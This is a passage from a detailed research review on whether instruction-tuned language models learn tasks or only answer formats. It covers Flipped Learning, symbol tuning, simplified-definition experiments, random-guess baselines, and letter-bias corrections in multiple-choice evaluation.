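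The method does worse than T0 when the answer words are familiar. With its usual templates, the large FLIPPED model scored 72.20 on RTE against T0's 80.91, 49.88 against 58.36 on WSC, and 39.26 against 51.64 on WiC, all of which use "yes" and "no" as answers. FLIPPED did better on most multiple-choice datasets, where the answers change from item to item, and scored 72.54 against 59.11 on a set of elementary science questions. Its average over all 14 common tasks was therefore only 1.73 points higher than T0's. Its scores also varied less between wordings of the instruction.

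This pattern fits label overfitting well. T0's advantage on yes/no tasks and its trouble with other words both seem to result from the same training. But the pattern doesn't support the claim that meta-training teaches only the answer format. The small FLIPPED model was trained on the same 20 datasets as the control and did better with unfamiliar words, so at least some of what those datasets teach can carry over to new answer words.

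Flipped Learning needs a list of permitted answers to compare, so it cannot write a summary or answer an open question. Ye and colleagues suggest that another language model could propose the candidate answers, but they did not test this. Training on free-form tasks is possible if the wrong answer comes from another item in the same dataset. A version trained this way on 52 datasets improved on MMLU but still scored below FLAN-T5, which was trained in the standard way on 473.

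### Symbol tuning

Another way to stop a model from relying on particular answer words is to keep changing them during training. Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) did this with Flan-PaLM in *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*. In the earlier study led by Jerry Wei, Flan-PaLM had tended not to follow reversed labels.

The prompts came from 22 classification datasets, with the instructions removed and the labels replaced by arbitrary symbols, drawn from about 30,000 numbers, letter combinations and unrelated words. A positive film review might be labelled "foo" and a negative one "bar", and the next prompt would use other symbols. Each prompt contained 2 to 10 demonstrations per class. Since neither an instruction nor a meaningful label reveals the task, the model must work out from the demonstrations which inputs go with which symbol.

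The test used 11 datasets that were absent from both rounds of training, symbols that the model had never seen as labels, and four demonstrations per class. The table gives average accuracy in percent before and after symbol tuning, where guessing yields 42.4:

| Parameters | Natural labels, instruction | Natural labels, no instruction | Symbols, instruction | Symbols, no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
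| 8 billion | 63.9 → 57.6 | 61.6 → 54.3 | 42.4 → 58.2 | 44.2 → 52.8 |
| 62 billion | 74.3 → 75.5 | 70.0 → 70.8 | 57.0 → 71.4 | 50.5 → 60.3 |
| 540 billion | 82.2 → 84.4 | 77.4 → 78.8 | 70.7 → 80.0 | 58.1 → 63.6 |

Before symbol tuning, the smallest model did no better than guessing when the labels were symbols, even with both an instruction and demonstrations. Symbol tuning raised its accuracy to 58.2 percent, higher than that of the 62-billion-parameter model without symbol tuning. Further training on ordinary instructions for the same number of steps brought only small gains, so the improvement came mostly from the symbols.

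In the two columns with symbols, adding an instruction raised the 62-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 6.5 points before symbol tuning and by 11.1 points after it, and the other two sizes show the same trend. The symbol-tuning data contained no instructions, so unfamiliar labels had evidently kept the models from using instructions as well as they could. This counts against the view that instruction-tuned models have learned only formats, although the prompts always included demonstrations.

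Symbol tuning also changed how the models handled reversed labels. When answers were scored by the reversed rule, the largest model's accuracy rose from 20.7 to 54.7 percent and the smallest model's from 26.5 to 53.0 percent. Guessing yields 50 percent, so on average the models no longer defaulted to the labels' ordinary meanings, but they didn't reliably adopt the new ones. They did clearly better than guessing on three of the six datasets. They also improved by up to 18.2 points on puzzles about lists of numbers and strings of binary digits, although the training data contained nothing similar.

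Training on symbol data lowered the smallest model's scores on natural labels by 6 to 7 points. Wei and colleagues suspect that the model learned to treat every label as arbitrary, even helpful ones. Training on only one or two datasets also hurt performance on natural labels. Mixing in ordinary instruction data may guard against these losses, and a mixture with 16 percent symbol data was enough for much of the gain on unfamiliar labels. The ability to follow reversed labels improved steadily as the share of symbol data grew.

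A model cannot work out the meaning of an arbitrary symbol without demonstrations, so symbol tuning included no zero-shot examples and does not solve the problem that Ye and colleagues found in T0. Zero-shot accuracy on MMLU stayed about the same after symbol tuning, falling by at most 1.7 points, but MMLU does not test whether a model can answer a familiar question with new answer words.

### Later uses of both ideas

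*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) applies the inversion used in Flipped Learning to grading free-form replies, a setting where the original method could not work. A small model reads a reply and guesses the instruction behind it, and the grade is the word overlap between the guess and the real instruction. On a test of picking the one reply in four that stays on topic, 13 small models averaged 59.6 percent with this method, compared with 27.3 percent for the best method that asked them to judge the replies directly. The advantage was much smaller for mathematics. Wang and colleagues leave out one-word answers, the case for which Ye and colleagues built Flipped Learning, because an answer like "yes" reveals far less about its instruction than a long reply does.

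Symbol tuning has spread to models that handle pictures and sound. In *SymDPO*, Jia, Jiang and colleagues (2024) started from the observation that a model for images and text did no worse when the pictures in its demonstrations were blank. They replaced the written answers in the demonstrations with random symbols, so that the model needed the pictures to work out what each symbol meant. Scores on VQAv2, a set of questions about images, rose by between half a point and two points.

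Agrawal and Ganapathy (2025), in *Spoken Language Understanding on Unseen Tasks With In-Context Learning*, kept the ordinary class names but shuffled their definitions. In one batch of training data, "neutral" might mean a hint of approval, and in another a hint of criticism, so the model had to rely on the definitions. They trained a speech model to judge sentiment and tested it on sorting remarks from bank calls into 18 kinds. With five demonstrations, it scored 47.0, against 19.3 after ordinary training and 22.6 after training with fixed symbols. Without demonstrations, it scored only 3.8. On the sentiment task, shuffling lowered the score from 64.7 to 54.3. When they trained on bank calls and tested on sentiment, shuffling beat ordinary training by only 3.5 points.

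Some developers now routinely vary the answer format. The training data for *MetaboLLM* (2026), a biochemistry model, uses nine styles of option label, such as "A." and "(a)", chosen at random. Varying the labels is a much milder change than using new answer words, but *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) reports that training on several question formats makes answers more consistent.

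Ordinary training still seems to tie models to what they already expect. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on tasks that depend on new information in the prompt, such as predicting a person's opinions from their earlier answers. Instruction tuning lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On tests of general ability, it lowered accuracy in only 2 of 24. To avoid this loss, they trained base models on many tasks that depend on new information, which mostly preserved the models' accuracy on unseen tasks of this kind and sometimes improved it. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) likewise found that models lose more of their ability to adapt to the prompt when training after the base stage is more intensive.

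The closest recent test of label overfitting is an audit of models that sort political texts. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) moved the definitions in a coding manual to different labels, so that "march", for example, might be given the definition of a rally. On news reports of protests, Mistral-7B followed the new definitions in 10.75 percent of cases and kept to the original labels in 55.80 percent. Mishra and colleagues then trained two models on correctly labelled texts and repeated the audit. Agreement with the original labels rose for both models on all three datasets, by 4.63 to 29.44 points. Use of the new definitions rose reliably in only one of the six combinations of model and dataset, by 1.96 points.

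These models were trained with no reason to expect a definition to move to a different label, and other models may be more flexible. *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (2025) describes an NLI item on which LLaMA-3 chose whichever label had the right definition, regardless of the label's name. It also reports that swapping definitions sharply lowered accuracy, as expected if models use them. In the audit by Mishra and colleagues, adding demonstrations that matched the moved definitions made the models follow the new scheme much more often.

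## Instructions stripped of everything but the list of answers

Ye and colleagues changed only the answer words in the instruction. In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) instead kept the list of permitted answers, deleted everything else in the instruction, and trained models on what remained. These models did almost as well on new tasks as models trained on full instructions.

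### One definition before and after

Kung and Peng worked with Natural Instructions v2, a collection of more than 800 English tasks, each with a written definition and worked examples. They took a T5 model with 770 million parameters, trained it on 756 tasks by the method behind Tk-Instruct (the instruction-tuned model that accompanies the collection), and tested it on 119 others. Each model received the same kind of definition in training and in the test. For a task about short stories, the three kinds look like this, with the original in paraphrase:

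| Definition | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | You see a story with a beginning, an ending and two possible middles. Answer 1 or 2 to pick the middle that makes the story implausible. If both would work, pick the one that makes less sense. |
| Simplified | Label: 1. Label: 2. |
| Empty | (no text) |

A task such as writing a question about a paragraph has no list of answers, so its simplified definition is empty. Kung and Peng scored classification tasks by exact match with the right answer, and generation tasks by Rouge-L, which measures how much of the reference answer's word sequence appears in the output.

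With 10 to 800 training items per task, the simplified definitions gave T5 almost the same scores as the originals, on both classification and generation. Kung and Peng repeated the comparison on two other models:

| Model and test | Original | Simplified |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion, classification | 59.19 | 56.61 |
| LLaMA, 7 billion, generation | 48.80 | 45.75 |
| T0, 3 billion, overall score on T0's data | 61.93 | 60.69 |

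Before training, LLaMA scored 4.40 on classification and 14.31 on generation. Training raised these scores by 55 and 34 points, respectively, and full definitions contributed only about 3 points to each gain.

The simplified prompts still contained worked examples, two for T5 and one for LLaMA. A solved example hints that the right answer is the implausible middle, which "Label: 1. Label: 2." alone does not. Kung and Peng altered the definitions and the examples in separate experiments, so one source of the task's meaning always stayed intact.

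Equal scores also don't prove that the model trained on full definitions disregarded them. They show only that a model can reach the same score without them. One task asks what a marked number refers to, with answers such as YEAR, AGE and REFERENCE, and REFERENCE is right for 94 percent of the items. The model trained on the full definition predicted REFERENCE 55 percent of the time, and the model trained on the simplified one 4 percent. Kung and Peng suspect that the full definition had this effect because it repeats the word eight times. But it also gives REFERENCE priority over the other answers, so a model that understood the rule would shift in the same direction. (Exact match hides the difference, because the right answer must also include some text from the input, which neither model got right.)

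### The random-guess baseline

To find out where the gains came from, Kung and Peng compared the trained model with a program that picks one of the permitted answers at random. An answer outside the list can never match exactly, so

accuracy = share of permitted answers × accuracy among permitted answers.

The last column of the table follows from dividing the second figure by the first. All figures are percentages for classification tasks:

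| | Permitted answers | Correct answers | Correct among permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, untuned | 27 | 12.78 | 47 |
| T5, one training item per task | 97 | 43 | 44 |
| Random guessing | 100 | 42.6 | 42.6 |

Training on one item per task (756 items) raised accuracy by 30 points, to about the level of guessing. The whole increase came from the model giving permitted answers more often, since accuracy among those answers fell slightly.

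The untuned model may have scored 47 percent because it gave its permitted answers mostly on easier tasks, such as those with only two options, where guessing yields 50 percent. The drop to 44 percent therefore does not show that training made the model worse at the tasks. The trained model could have scored 43 percent by solving some tasks and doing worse than chance on others, for instance if it picked the plausible middle of each story, so that score does not prove it was guessing.

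The size of this effect depends on the scoring method. Under rank classification, an untuned model already scores near chance, so this effect cannot add 30 points.

*Did You Read the Instructions?* offers an independent check on the same collection. It gives Rouge-L scores on classification tasks for two sizes of T5, with two demonstrations in every prompt:

| Definition in training and test | 770 million | 3 billion |
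|---|---|---|
| None | 53.52 | 55.64 |
| Without the meanings of the labels | 57.42 | 61.28 |
| Full | 60.20 | 70.82 |

Without a definition, the smaller model did no better than picking a permitted answer at random, which scores 53.36 here. With full definitions, the larger model beat guessing by more than twice as many points as the smaller one. Deleting the meanings of the labels lowered the smaller model's score by about 3 points and the larger model's by more than 9. A definition does not have to be long, though. The larger model scored 73.43 with a short form that replaced the definition and gave only the task's category, domain, type of reasoning and permitted answers.

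That form leaves out most of the wording but still names the task, which Kung and Peng's simplified definitions don't. The two studies' results are consistent for the 770-million-parameter model but harder to reconcile for larger models, since LLaMA lost so little from simplification, although the studies used different test tasks and scoring.

### Forcing T0 to choose a permitted answer

Constrained decoding lets a model generate only text that leads to one of the permitted answers. Kung and Peng applied it to T0 and to a Tk-Instruct model with 770 million parameters, which they had trained on 10 items per task:

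| Model | Permitted answers | Correct, unconstrained | Correct, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | 64.61 | 34.03 | 51.31 |
| Tk-Instruct | 96.23 | 44.29 | 47.12 |

Without the constraint, T0 did worse than random guessing and trailed Tk-Instruct by ten points. With it, T0 gained 17 points and took the lead. If the constraint didn't change answers that were already on the list, the whole gain came from the 35 percent of items on which T0 had given an unlisted answer. T0 would then have been right on about 49 percent of those items with the constraint, compared with 53 percent of the others. This would mean that it had handled both groups about equally well and had often just failed to word its answer as expected.

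Constrained scoring can itself affect the results, however. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, trained Qwen3-8B to judge whether a product fits a search query, then measured how much accuracy varied between rewordings of the instruction. Training seemed to make the model more sensitive to wording when it wrote its answers freely, but not when Choi compared the probabilities of the two labels. Average accuracy was similar under both methods, and more than 99.8 percent of the free answers were valid labels, so invalid answers cannot explain the difference.

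### Signs of learning beyond the format

With 200 training items per task, Kung and Peng's model reached 52 percent. Guessing from the answer list alone would account for 30 of the 39 points it gained, or about three quarters. The other 9 points count against the strong claim that the gains come entirely from learning the format, but they do not show that the model used the definitions, since the worked examples and the inputs also help to identify a task. LLaMA's result supports the same conclusion, because even with simplified definitions it beat random guessing by 14 points.

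Kung and Peng also kept the full definitions but trained T5 on examples whose answers had the right form but were wrong. With up to 50 training items per task, this barely lowered its scores, and with 200 the correct examples were only slightly better. However, wrong examples at test time lowered the scores of every model, including the one trained on wrong examples.

The largest losses came on analogies such as "soda : can. water : ?", where the answer is "bottle". Min and colleagues had found that random labels at test time did little harm, but they had tested classification and multiple-choice questions. An analogy task has no fixed list of permitted answers, and an example has to show which relation between the words counts, information the models evidently used.

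Kung and Peng then tested Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained on replies from an OpenAI model, without training it on Natural Instructions. Simplified definitions lowered its generation score from 44.40 to 34.80, but its classification score only from 45.08 to 41.66. The small loss on classification is weak evidence about whether Alpaca uses definitions, because it was barely above random guessing to begin with. The loss on generation is better evidence that a model uses them, although part of it may have occurred because Alpaca was not used to prompts without instructions.

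None of the models had more than 7 billion parameters, and Kung and Peng did not study training from human feedback, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT. They also note that a base model may already understand instructions to some degree. An experiment that changes only the later training would miss any such understanding.

### Base models with demonstrations

The comparison is fairer when the base model has another way to identify the task and the format. In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) compared instruction-tuned models with base models given correct demonstrations. They trained 90 models from Llama-2 and Mistral, mostly on 37 tasks from the FLAN collection. For tasks with fixed answers, they matched each reply to the most similar permitted answer, which removes much of the penalty for unusual wording.

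The table shows accuracy in percent for Llama-2 with 13 billion parameters. The training data included MNLI and BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage). It did not include QNLI (deciding whether a sentence answers a question) or StoryCloze (choosing the right ending for a story), but it did include related tasks. The last three tasks came from outside the FLAN collection.

| Task | Guessing | Base | Base with demonstrations | Instruction-tuned |
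|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 33 | 32.1 | 41.5 | 73.9 |
| BoolQ | 50 | 41.8 | 65.1 | 82.3 |
| QNLI | 50 | 51.5 | 51.3 | 61.7 |
| StoryCloze | 50 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 81.6 |
| Social situations | 33 | 36.9 | 63.7 | 61.1 |
| Logical deduction | 20 | 18.9 | 28.7 | 26.6 |
| Tracking objects | 14 | 14.6 | 14.0 | 13.2 |

On the three outside tasks, instruction tuning had about the same effect as demonstrations, and neither helped with tracking objects. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning creates no fundamentally new abilities and that a model's original training data limits what it can do. They also report a significant correlation across tasks between the performance of the two kinds of model.

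The correlation only weakly supports that conclusion. The tasks differ in chance level and scoring method, so even two models that guessed at random would score higher on a two-way task than on a seven-way one. QNLI also fits the conclusion poorly. The instruction-tuned model scored almost 12 points above chance on this task, which was outside its training data, while the base model stayed near chance even with demonstrations. More or better demonstrations might have helped the base model, but these results alone suggest that tuning added something.

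Bigoulaeva and colleagues also replaced the names of the input fields, such as "Premise" and "Hypothesis", with neutral ones such as "Input 1" and "Input 2". They report that both kinds of model got worse, and infer that both rely on patterns from their original training. Their detailed scores, from a single training run, support this only for the base model with demonstrations, which scored lower on 12 of 19 tasks and dropped 3.0 points on average. The instruction-tuned model in this test, which had learned to write its own demonstrations before answering, scored lower on 11 tasks but gained 2.6 points on average, mainly because its score on turning data into sentences rose from 15.7 to 51.6.

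### Training at four distances from NLI

The same study tested whether the content of the training tasks matters. Bigoulaeva and colleagues trained four versions of the 13-billion-parameter model and tested each on two NLI datasets, averaging over three runs:

| Training tasks | QNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Text generation only | 54.28 | 37.59 |
| All types except NLI | 66.33 | 51.20 |
| All other types plus QNLI | 74.43 | 56.48 |
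| All other types plus MNLI | 68.00 | 64.80 |

Accuracy rose as the training tasks became more similar to the test task. On MNLI, it was 37.59 after training on generation tasks, 51.20 after other kinds of language understanding tasks, 56.48 after the related task QNLI, and 64.80 after MNLI itself. The trend was not statistically significant, which Bigoulaeva and colleagues attribute to the small number of test tasks.

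Adding tasks other than NLI produced the largest gain on both datasets, 12 to 14 points. Many of these tasks have a fixed set of answers, unlike text generation, so learning to choose between answers could account for part of the gain. But the tasks also train skills such as reading comprehension, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

Adding QNLI to the training for MNLI is a better test of content, because QNLI has two permitted answers and MNLI has three. The average gain in accuracy was 5.3 points, but one run gained 12 points and the others only about 2 each. This is slight evidence that content carries over between formats, contrary to the soft-prompt comparison, in which a sentiment task with matching answers helped more than a paraphrase task.

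Mistral did not follow the pattern. Its accuracy on QNLI fell from 60.40 to 52.88 percent when MNLI was added to the training data. Bigoulaeva and colleagues left Mistral out of their analysis because its replies were hard to score. It sometimes printed every option and put a check mark beside the one it chose, which a person could follow but the scoring program often could not parse. In this test too, a badly formatted answer could therefore be mistaken for a lack of ability.

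### Ability or response format

As *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out, a higher score after later training could mean that the training created an ability or that it made an existing one easier to use. One way to tell these apart is to measure how much information a base model needs before it can do the task.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, made this idea precise. The hypothesis in the title holds that a model gains nearly all its knowledge in its original training and that later training mainly teaches it which style of response to use. For a task T, a target score δ and a model θ, they define the remaining complexity as

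C(T_δ | θ) = min {length of P : score of P with access to θ ≥ δ},

where P is a computer program that may use the model. The length covers whatever P adds, such as a prompt, training examples or changed parameters.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, three base models scored below 30 percent. A program of 4,358 bits, about as much data as a short paragraph, raised the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2 percent. That little information can hardly teach a model arithmetic, so the model must already have had most of the ability. But the best score obtained from another model, SmolLM3, rose from 58.4 percent before later training to 82.8 percent after it. This 24-point gain makes it hard to maintain that later training changes only style, though it is not a clean measure of new ability, because the training included GSM8K problems and a better program for the base model may exist.

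*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where base models outperformed instruction-tuned ones. The study tested models with 0.6 billion to 1 trillion parameters and counted a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts was right. On GSM8K without demonstrations, the instruction-tuned Llama3-70B had a solve rate 32.7 percentage points lower than its base model's. On harder mathematics problems, instruction tuning raised a smaller Llama model's solve rate from 29.0 to 67.2 percent.

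Munjal and colleagues' sampling method favored the base models. They made these models start each attempt with a different token but sampled the tuned models' answers in the ordinary way, and more varied attempts are an advantage when only the best of 20 counts. Their results on medical calculations need particular caution because two base models have identical scores in six of seven categories, which suggests an error. The results also depend on the grading program. The base version of Qwen3-14B led its tuned version by 10.8 points under one grader and by 0.8 under another.

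Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, ran an experiment similar to Kung and Peng's but damaged the instructions instead of deleting them. They trained Qwen and Llama models on instructions with missing, shuffled, replaced or misspelled words. Llama-3.1-8B scored 66.0 percent on MMLU after training on damaged instructions only, and 65.8 after training on clean ones. But the base model also scored 65.8, so MMLU could hardly reveal a difference between the two kinds of training. Most of the changes affected only a quarter of the words, which usually leaves an instruction readable.

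The experiments by Gan and colleagues give the clearest recent evidence that a learned skill can be tied to the answer format, but they also show the limits of that tie. Across all their tasks and models, training raised accuracy by at least 10 points in 70 combinations of task and format. In 20 of these, less than a fifth of the gain carried over to the other formats. In the other 50, at least a fifth did, so the skill was not wholly tied to the format. The format also sometimes affected whether the model learned the task. On COPA, training on the same content raised accuracy by 43 points in one format and by 4 in another.

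Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that the answer depends on what the base model can already do. Qu trained three small models on artificial multi-step tasks using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct solutions. Some models could carry out every step reliably but learned nothing, because they never produced a complete solution that could be rewarded. After modest training on combined steps, reinforcement learning brought large gains.

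## Option labels and question formats in models of 2025 and 2026

Developers now routinely measure language models with multiple-choice questions, where the answers are usually the letters A to D. A model can fail to work out the answer or fail to match it to a letter, and an accuracy score does not show which happened. Several recent studies show how far newer models still depend on the answer-choice format by changing the labels, the order of the options or the whole form of the question while keeping its content.

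### Correcting a preference for certain letters

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, found that models favour certain option letters whatever the options contain. Their correction, PriDe, treats the probability of a letter as the product of two parts. One is the prior, which is how much the model favours the letter in general, and the other is its preference for the option beside that letter. If d is the letter and o the option,

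P(d | question, options) ∝ P_prior(d) × P_content(o).

To estimate the model's prior for each letter, the tester repeats the question, rotating the options until every letter has been paired with every option. Averaging the logarithms of a letter's probabilities over these rotations then cancels the influence of the options' content. The tester corrects the original answer by dividing each letter's original probability by its prior.

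Suppose the two Iraq headlines come with the options "it follows" and "it does not follow", and a model gives these invented probabilities:

| Step | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Order 1: A is "it follows", B is "it does not follow" | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Order 2: A is "it does not follow", B is "it follows" | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Estimated prior | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Order 1 divided by the prior | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| The same, rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

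The model picks A in both orders, so its two answers conflict. To get the prior, the tester multiplies the two probabilities in each column, takes the square root and rescales. After the tester divides the model's probabilities by this prior, B, the correct answer, scores highest in the first order.

Rotating the options for every question would multiply the computation a test requires. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) explains that PriDe therefore rotates them only for a small sample of questions and applies the average prior to the rest. Zheng and colleagues found that the estimate was stable for samples of 2 to 20 percent of the test, and that a prior estimated in one subject area also worked in others. A model's letter bias is therefore largely constant across questions. Label overfitting in T0 was different, since subtracting a constant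 preference for certain answer words lowered T0's scores.

PriDe needs the probability of each letter, which commercial services rarely reveal. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, concludes that reordering the options is the only workable remedy when these probabilities are unavailable. Zheng and colleagues attribute models' bias mainly to the option's letter, whereas *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) found that its place in the list mattered more on legal questions.

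### Letters, numbers and Roman numerals

Lim and Lim (2025), in *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, tested whether models can use whichever labels a prompt specifies. They gave 20 instruction-tuned open models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, questions from MMLU and from MMLU-Pro, a harder version with up to ten options. The options had letters, ordinary numbers or Roman numerals. An instruction told the model to pick the correct option and reply with only its label, and a reply counted as correct only if it matched that label exactly. In a second condition, Lim and Lim removed the instruction. The table shows average accuracy in percent, and the change in points for the 17 models they tested without the instruction:

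| Test | Letters | Numbers | Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, with instruction | 42.16 | 63.06 | 32.62 |
| MMLU-Pro, with instruction | 22.33 | 35.50 | 20.17 |
| MMLU, change without instruction | -5.71 | -1.87 | -10.84 |
| MMLU-Pro, change without instruction | -2.93 | -2.55 | -8.51 |

Ten of the 20 models scored below the 25 percent expected from guessing on MMLU when the answer options were labeled with Roman numerals, but none did when the labels were numbers. Llama-3.1-70B scored 80.60 percent with numbers and 8.40 percent with Roman numerals. Lack of knowledge cannot explain a score so far below chance, especially in a model that answers the same questions well with other labels.

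On MMLU-Pro, the models used a permitted label in 98.81 percent of replies when the labels were numbers, but only in 51.22 percent with letters and 44.12 percent with Roman numerals. When asked for a letter, Qwen2.5-3B gave one in 7 percent of its replies, but gave either a letter or a number in 97 percent, so it was evidently writing "2" instead of "B". The model clearly failed to follow a simple format instruction, but it may still have known the answers. The published tables do not show how many of these numbers matched the right option.

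Dividing accuracy by the share of replies that used a permitted label, as with Kung and Peng's results, helps separate the two kinds of failure. OLMo-2-32B used a permitted label in at least 96 percent of its replies with every style, and its accuracy hardly varied, at 43.69 percent with letters, 44.87 with numbers and 42.13 with Roman numerals. Llama-3.1-70B gave a letter in only a third of its replies, but nearly four fifths of those letters were correct. That figure may overstate its knowledge, because it may have given letters mostly on easier questions. Still, its low score with letters comes mostly from the replies that contained no letter.

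At least one published score must be wrong, because Llama-3.3-70B is listed at 53.09 percent on MMLU-Pro with Roman numerals but used a Roman numeral in only 16.50 percent of its replies. The true average for Roman numerals is therefore probably lower than the table shows.

Lim and Lim take the lower scores without an instruction as evidence that instructions help with the task. But the instruction also asked the model to reply with only the label. Without this request, a model may write out the whole option, which exact matching counts as wrong even if the option is correct.

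Another condition kept the labels but deleted the option text. Accuracy on MMLU averaged 23.34 percent with numbers, close to guessing, but only 13.90 percent with letters and 12.97 percent with Roman numerals. Lim and Lim conclude that the models cannot carry out the instruction even when they have no other task. However, an empty list has no correct option, and a response that points this out also scores zero. On MMLU-Pro, adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the share of permitted letters only from 51 to 58 percent, which was not statistically significant.

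Lim and Lim also compared five of the models with their base versions on MMLU-Pro, with and without worked examples. Instruction tuning raised mean accuracy in nine of the ten comparisons but narrowed the gap between the best and worst label styles in only five. Any widening was less than 7 points, while the gap for Qwen2.5-14B narrowed by about 26 points in both comparisons.

Qwen2.5-14B is also the study's best example of tuning that mostly taught the format. Without worked examples, tuning raised its accuracy by 0.96 points with numbers, 13.93 with letters and 30.34 with Roman numerals. With numbers, the base model already answered about as many questions correctly as the tuned one, so the large gains came from better use of the other labels. This supports the strong claim for one model on one knowledge test. All the models in the study ran in compressed, 4-bit form, and none was commercial.

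### One question in four formats

A change of label is small compared with a change from multiple choice to an open question. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* covers the larger change. The researchers started from six collections of multiple-choice questions in English and Chinese and kept 11,842 questions that also made sense without their options. Language models then rewrote each question in four formats, with three wordings per format. One question describes an economy with an income of 1000, consumption of 700, government spending of 150 and, at the given interest rate, investment of 200:

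| Format | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | What are net exports? A: 150. B: -150. C: -50. D: 50. | C |
| True/false | Net exports are -50. Is this correct? | True |
| Fill in the blank | Net exports are ____. | -50 |
| Open | What are net exports? | -50 |

A model solved a question in a given format if it got at least two of the three wordings right. The researchers trained GLM4-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, in several ways and tested it on 2,366 questions that were not in the training data. The table shows the percentage solved in each format, in at least one format and in all four:

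| Training | Multiple choice | True/false | Blank | Open | At least one | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.69 | 62.55 | 24.78 | 26.60 | 76.69 | 12.08 |
| Multiple choice only | 53.20 | 63.54 | 22.61 | 26.57 | 81.57 | 12.09 |
| 30 percent of questions in all formats | 51.56 | 73.92 | 27.98 | 30.66 | 90.41 | 16.95 |
| All questions in all formats | 52.65 | 77.47 | 32.53 | 34.21 | 92.22 | 19.61 |

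The training runs in the second and third rows used the same number of examples, so the difference between their scores comes from the mix of formats. Training on multiple choice alone raised the multiple-choice score by 5.5 points but did not improve the score on open questions. Gan and colleagues had also found this pattern.

The researchers measure consistency by dividing the last column by the one before it. This ratio rose from 15.75 to 21.26 percent when the model trained on all the questions in all formats, but it understates the model's consistency because many of the questions "solved" once were probably lucky guesses. Random guessing would solve half of the true/false items by the two-out-of-three rule, and about 58 percent of four-option questions in at least one format.

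Fill-in questions are a better starting point for measuring consistency because their answers are hard to guess. Of the questions the untrained model solved in fill-in format, it solved 49 percent in all four formats. This share rose to 60 percent after full training and to 53 percent after training on multiple choice only. By this measure, the model was already fairly consistent before training, and training on varied formats still improved its consistency.

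Larger model size also helped. Without this training, GLM4-32B solved 25.99 percent of the questions in all four formats, more than the smaller model did after full training. Training raised its score to 31.11 percent.

It is not known whether the benefit carries over to new formats. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the trained models gained 0.9 points on multiple choice, 0.1 on true/false and 1.2 on open questions. The content of these tasks was new, but the training had included all three formats. A proper test would leave one format out of training and then evaluate the models on it.

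### Correct reasoning and the wrong option

An experiment can also grade a model's reasoning separately from its final choice. Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways …*, did this by hand for five models, on 300 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and 300 puzzles about where people and objects are. In one version, each problem had four wrong answers followed by "Something else", which was always the right choice. The table shows the percentages for the mathematics problems:

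| Model | Correct reasoning | Correct option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.67 | 97.67 |
| GPT-3.5 | 80.00 | 16.67 |
| Llama-3 8B | 76.67 | 19.00 |
| Gemma 7B | 54.00 | 2.00 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 42.00 | 5.33 |

GPT-3.5 calculated the right number four times out of five, but then usually chose a wrong number from the list instead of "Something else". The models often picked the option nearest to their own result, or recalculated until they reached a listed number. This is an unusually clear case of a model that can do the task but fails at the answer format. GPT-4o did not have this problem, though some of its correct choices came from faulty reasoning, since a wrong result can also lead to "Something else".

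Replacing "Something else" with the more familiar "None of the above" roughly doubled GPT-3.5's score on these items, from 16.67 to 32.33 percent. The new wording made no significant difference when there were eleven options instead of five.

On true/false mathematics problems, Gemma scored 98.33 percent when the correct answer was "True", although only 57 percent of its reasoning was right. It scored 10 percent when the correct answer was "False". The high score came from a tendency to answer "True", and an average over both kinds of question would have hidden most of this bias.

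GPT-3.5 was also sensitive to the answer words. On questions whose correct answer was "True" or "Yes", it scored 75.67 percent with "True or False" and 49.00 percent with "Yes or No". Webson and Pavlick had found the opposite preference in T0. When Song and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to solve the problem before choosing, the scores were 80.33 and 80.00 percent. The words mattered mainly when the model answered before calculating.

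Song and colleagues did not vary the labels because Zheng and colleagues had found no significant difference between letters and numbers. That finding seems to contradict Lim and Lim, but the scoring method may explain the discrepancy. Rank classification, which PriDe relies on, never records a number as the answer when the options are labeled with letters.

### Lettered options or the text of the answers

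Some questions suit one format better than another. In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of scoring 22 open models. In one, the prompt lists lettered options and the model chooses a letter. In the other, the prompt contains only the question, and the tester applies rank classification to the full text of the answers, with scores adjusted for length.

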